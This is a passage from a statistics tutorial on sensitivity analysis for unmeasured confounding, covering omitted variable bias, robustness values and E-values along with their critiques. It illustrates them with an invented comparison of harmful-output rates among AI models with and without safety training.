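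If every model in a row of the table has exactly that row's rate, then a = 0.36, b = 1, sY = 5.6 points and sX = 0.5. The bias is 0.75 × 11.2 = 8.4 points, as before.

The robustness value is the level that a and b would both have to reach to remove the whole estimate. For the raw drop in this example, it is 59%. The data mix is above that level for the outcome (100%) but below it for the treatment (36%), so the robustness value alone doesn't show whether this confounder is strong enough, and the analyst has to return to the formula. Cinelli and Hazlett also recommend reporting an extreme case, in which the confounder explains all the remaining variation in the outcome. To remove the estimate, it would then have to explain 46% of the variation in safety training. The data mix explains only 36%, so a small effect remains.

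The formula also covers several confounders at once. Their combined bias can't be larger than that of a single confounder with the same two shares, even if their effects are not linear.

*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) adapts the method to treatments that whole groups receive together. Safety training is an example, since it applies to all of a model's responses. The adapted method uses each group's average outcome.

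### The E-value

For risks and rates, VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, propose a measure based on ratios. The E-value is the smallest ratio by which a missing confounder would have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole result. If RR is the observed risk ratio, then

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio below 1, the analyst inverts it first. The 200 models have a raw rate of 17.2% without safety training and 6.8% with it, so RR = 17.2/6.8 = 2.53 and

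E = 2.53 + √(2.53 × 1.53) ≈ 4.50

The formula comes from a limit on how much a confounder can distort a ratio. Let q be the imbalance ratio, meaning how many times more common the confounder is in one group than in the other. Let r be the outcome ratio, meaning how many times higher the confounder makes the risk, taken from whichever treatment group has the larger ratio. The confounder can change the observed ratio by a factor of at most

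B = (q × r) / (q + r − 1)

The E-value is what q and r must be if they are equal and B is just large enough to explain the observed ratio.

We can check this against the data mix, which the analyst doesn't know. Uncurated data is four times as common among models without safety training, 80% against 20%, so q = 4. It multiplies the harmful-output rate by 18/4 = 4.5 among trained models and by 20/6 = 3.3 among untrained ones, so r = 4.5. Then

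B = (4 × 4.5) / (4 + 4.5 − 1) = 2.4

The data mix therefore could not quite explain the whole ratio of 2.53. The smallest true ratio consistent with a confounder this strong is 2.53/2.4 = 1.05. The true adjusted ratio is 13/11 = 1.18, so the data mix inflated the result by a factor of 2.14.

The limit of 2.4 is the worst case, in which all the untrained models and a quarter of the trained ones have uncurated data, and such data always multiplies the rate by 4.5. *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* gives conditions under which such limits are exact. VanderWeele and Ding warn that a confounder as strong as the E-value could explain the result but wouldn't necessarily do so.

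In a study they use as an example, infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as infants who were only breastfed. The E-value is 7.2 for this ratio and 3.0 for the lower end of its 95% interval, which runs from 1.8 to 8.7. They recommend reporting both E-values, because a weaker confounder is enough to make the interval include 1, which would mean no effect.

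A very precise estimate can still have a low E-value. Suppose the harmful-output rate falls from 6% to 5.5% across thousands of models (invented figures). The drop may be far too large to be chance, but its E-value is only 1.4.

The same method works for thresholds other than no effect. A developer might adopt safety training only if it cuts harmful outputs by at least a third, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.5. A confounder would have to account for a factor of 1.69 to bring 2.53 down to 1.5, and the E-value for 1.69 is 2.8.

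### How plausible is a confounder that strong?

An E-value depends only on the observed ratio, so it doesn't show whether a confounder strong enough to explain the result exists. If a randomised rollout and a comparison of two companies' models both found a ratio of 2.53, both would have an E-value of 4.50, although the randomised result is much more credible. VanderWeele and Ding accept that the E-value needs context and propose no cut-off. They note that, of two studies with the same E-value, one that has adjusted for many related variables is more robust than one that has adjusted for few.

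Setting the two ratios equal can also make a result look more robust than it is. In Nakao and Takemoto's hospital-robot tests, the median violation rate was 3.07 times as high for open-weight models as for proprietary ones. If we treat the medians as averages, the E-value is 5.6. But if every open-weight model had some trait that no proprietary model had, such as a small fine-tuning budget, the imbalance ratio would have no upper limit. The trait would then only need to multiply the violation rate by 3.07 to explain the whole gap.

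Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019) warned in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* that the automatic calculation of E-values may give researchers an excuse not to think seriously about confounding. In *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) reviewed how researchers used them. Few of the papers concluded that confounding threatened their results, but the E-values in those few overlapped with the E-values in the rest. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) reply in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* that papers without E-values are hardly better, since 52 of the 69 in the review's comparison group didn't discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

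Several moderate confounders can bias a comparison as much as one strong one. In the 200-model example, a single confounder needs ratios of 4.5 to explain away the result. Two confounders would need ratios of about 2.6 each, and three about 2.1 each, if their effects multiply and they are independent within each treatment group. VanderWeele and Ding describe twofold or threefold effects as uncommon in medicine and social science, but developers differ in many ways at once. VanderWeele and Mathur acknowledge that even a large E-value may provide little evidence of causation when there are several unmeasured confounders. They think the data are probably unsuitable for the question if three or four important confounders are known to be missing.

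One way to judge whether a strong unmeasured confounder is plausible is to compare it with the measured ones. If none of the measured confounders has an association near 4.5, an unmeasured one that strong may seem unlikely. Cinelli and Hazlett apply this method to a survey from Darfur, in which people injured in attacks on their villages held more favourable views of peace. They argue that gender was probably the most important influence on who was targeted within a village, because attackers singled out women for sexual violence. The robustness value is 13.9%, while a confounder as strong as gender would explain 12% of the remaining variation in attitudes and 1% of that in injuries. Even a confounder three times as strong as gender would leave about a third of the estimated effect, though the result might no longer be statistically significant.

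A calculation that uses a measured confounder as a benchmark for an unmeasured one has to correct for the unmeasured one's effect on that benchmark. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a treatment with no effect and two equally strong confounders, one of them unmeasured. Using the measured confounder's apparent strength as the benchmark reduced the estimate from 0.5 to only 0.31, instead of to zero. The treatment is a collider between the two confounders, so holding it fixed made the measured one look weaker than it was. Their formula corrects for this and gives zero.

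Using a measured confounder to judge how strong an unmeasured one could be can mislead, even when the calculation is correct. Suppose the analyst of the 200 models had recorded compute, and both of its ratios were 1.5 (an invented figure). Another confounder of that strength could reduce the observed ratio only from 2.53 to 2.25, so the safety training would seem to work well. But the missing variable is the data mix, which is much stronger. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that bias from observed variables need not indicate the bias from unobserved ones. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that the comparison also depends on which variables were recorded. Analysts therefore need a reason, based on knowledge of how developers build models, to believe that they have measured the strongest confounders.

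Experiments on other models can supply part of that knowledge. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B gave unsafe responses 5.5 times as often when its extra training stage contained no unsafe prompts as it did with the usual mix. If two models differed in this way as well as in an output filter, the association between training data and the outcome could exceed the 4.5 in the invented example. An E-value of 4.5 would then give little reassurance to an analyst comparing the models to judge the filter.
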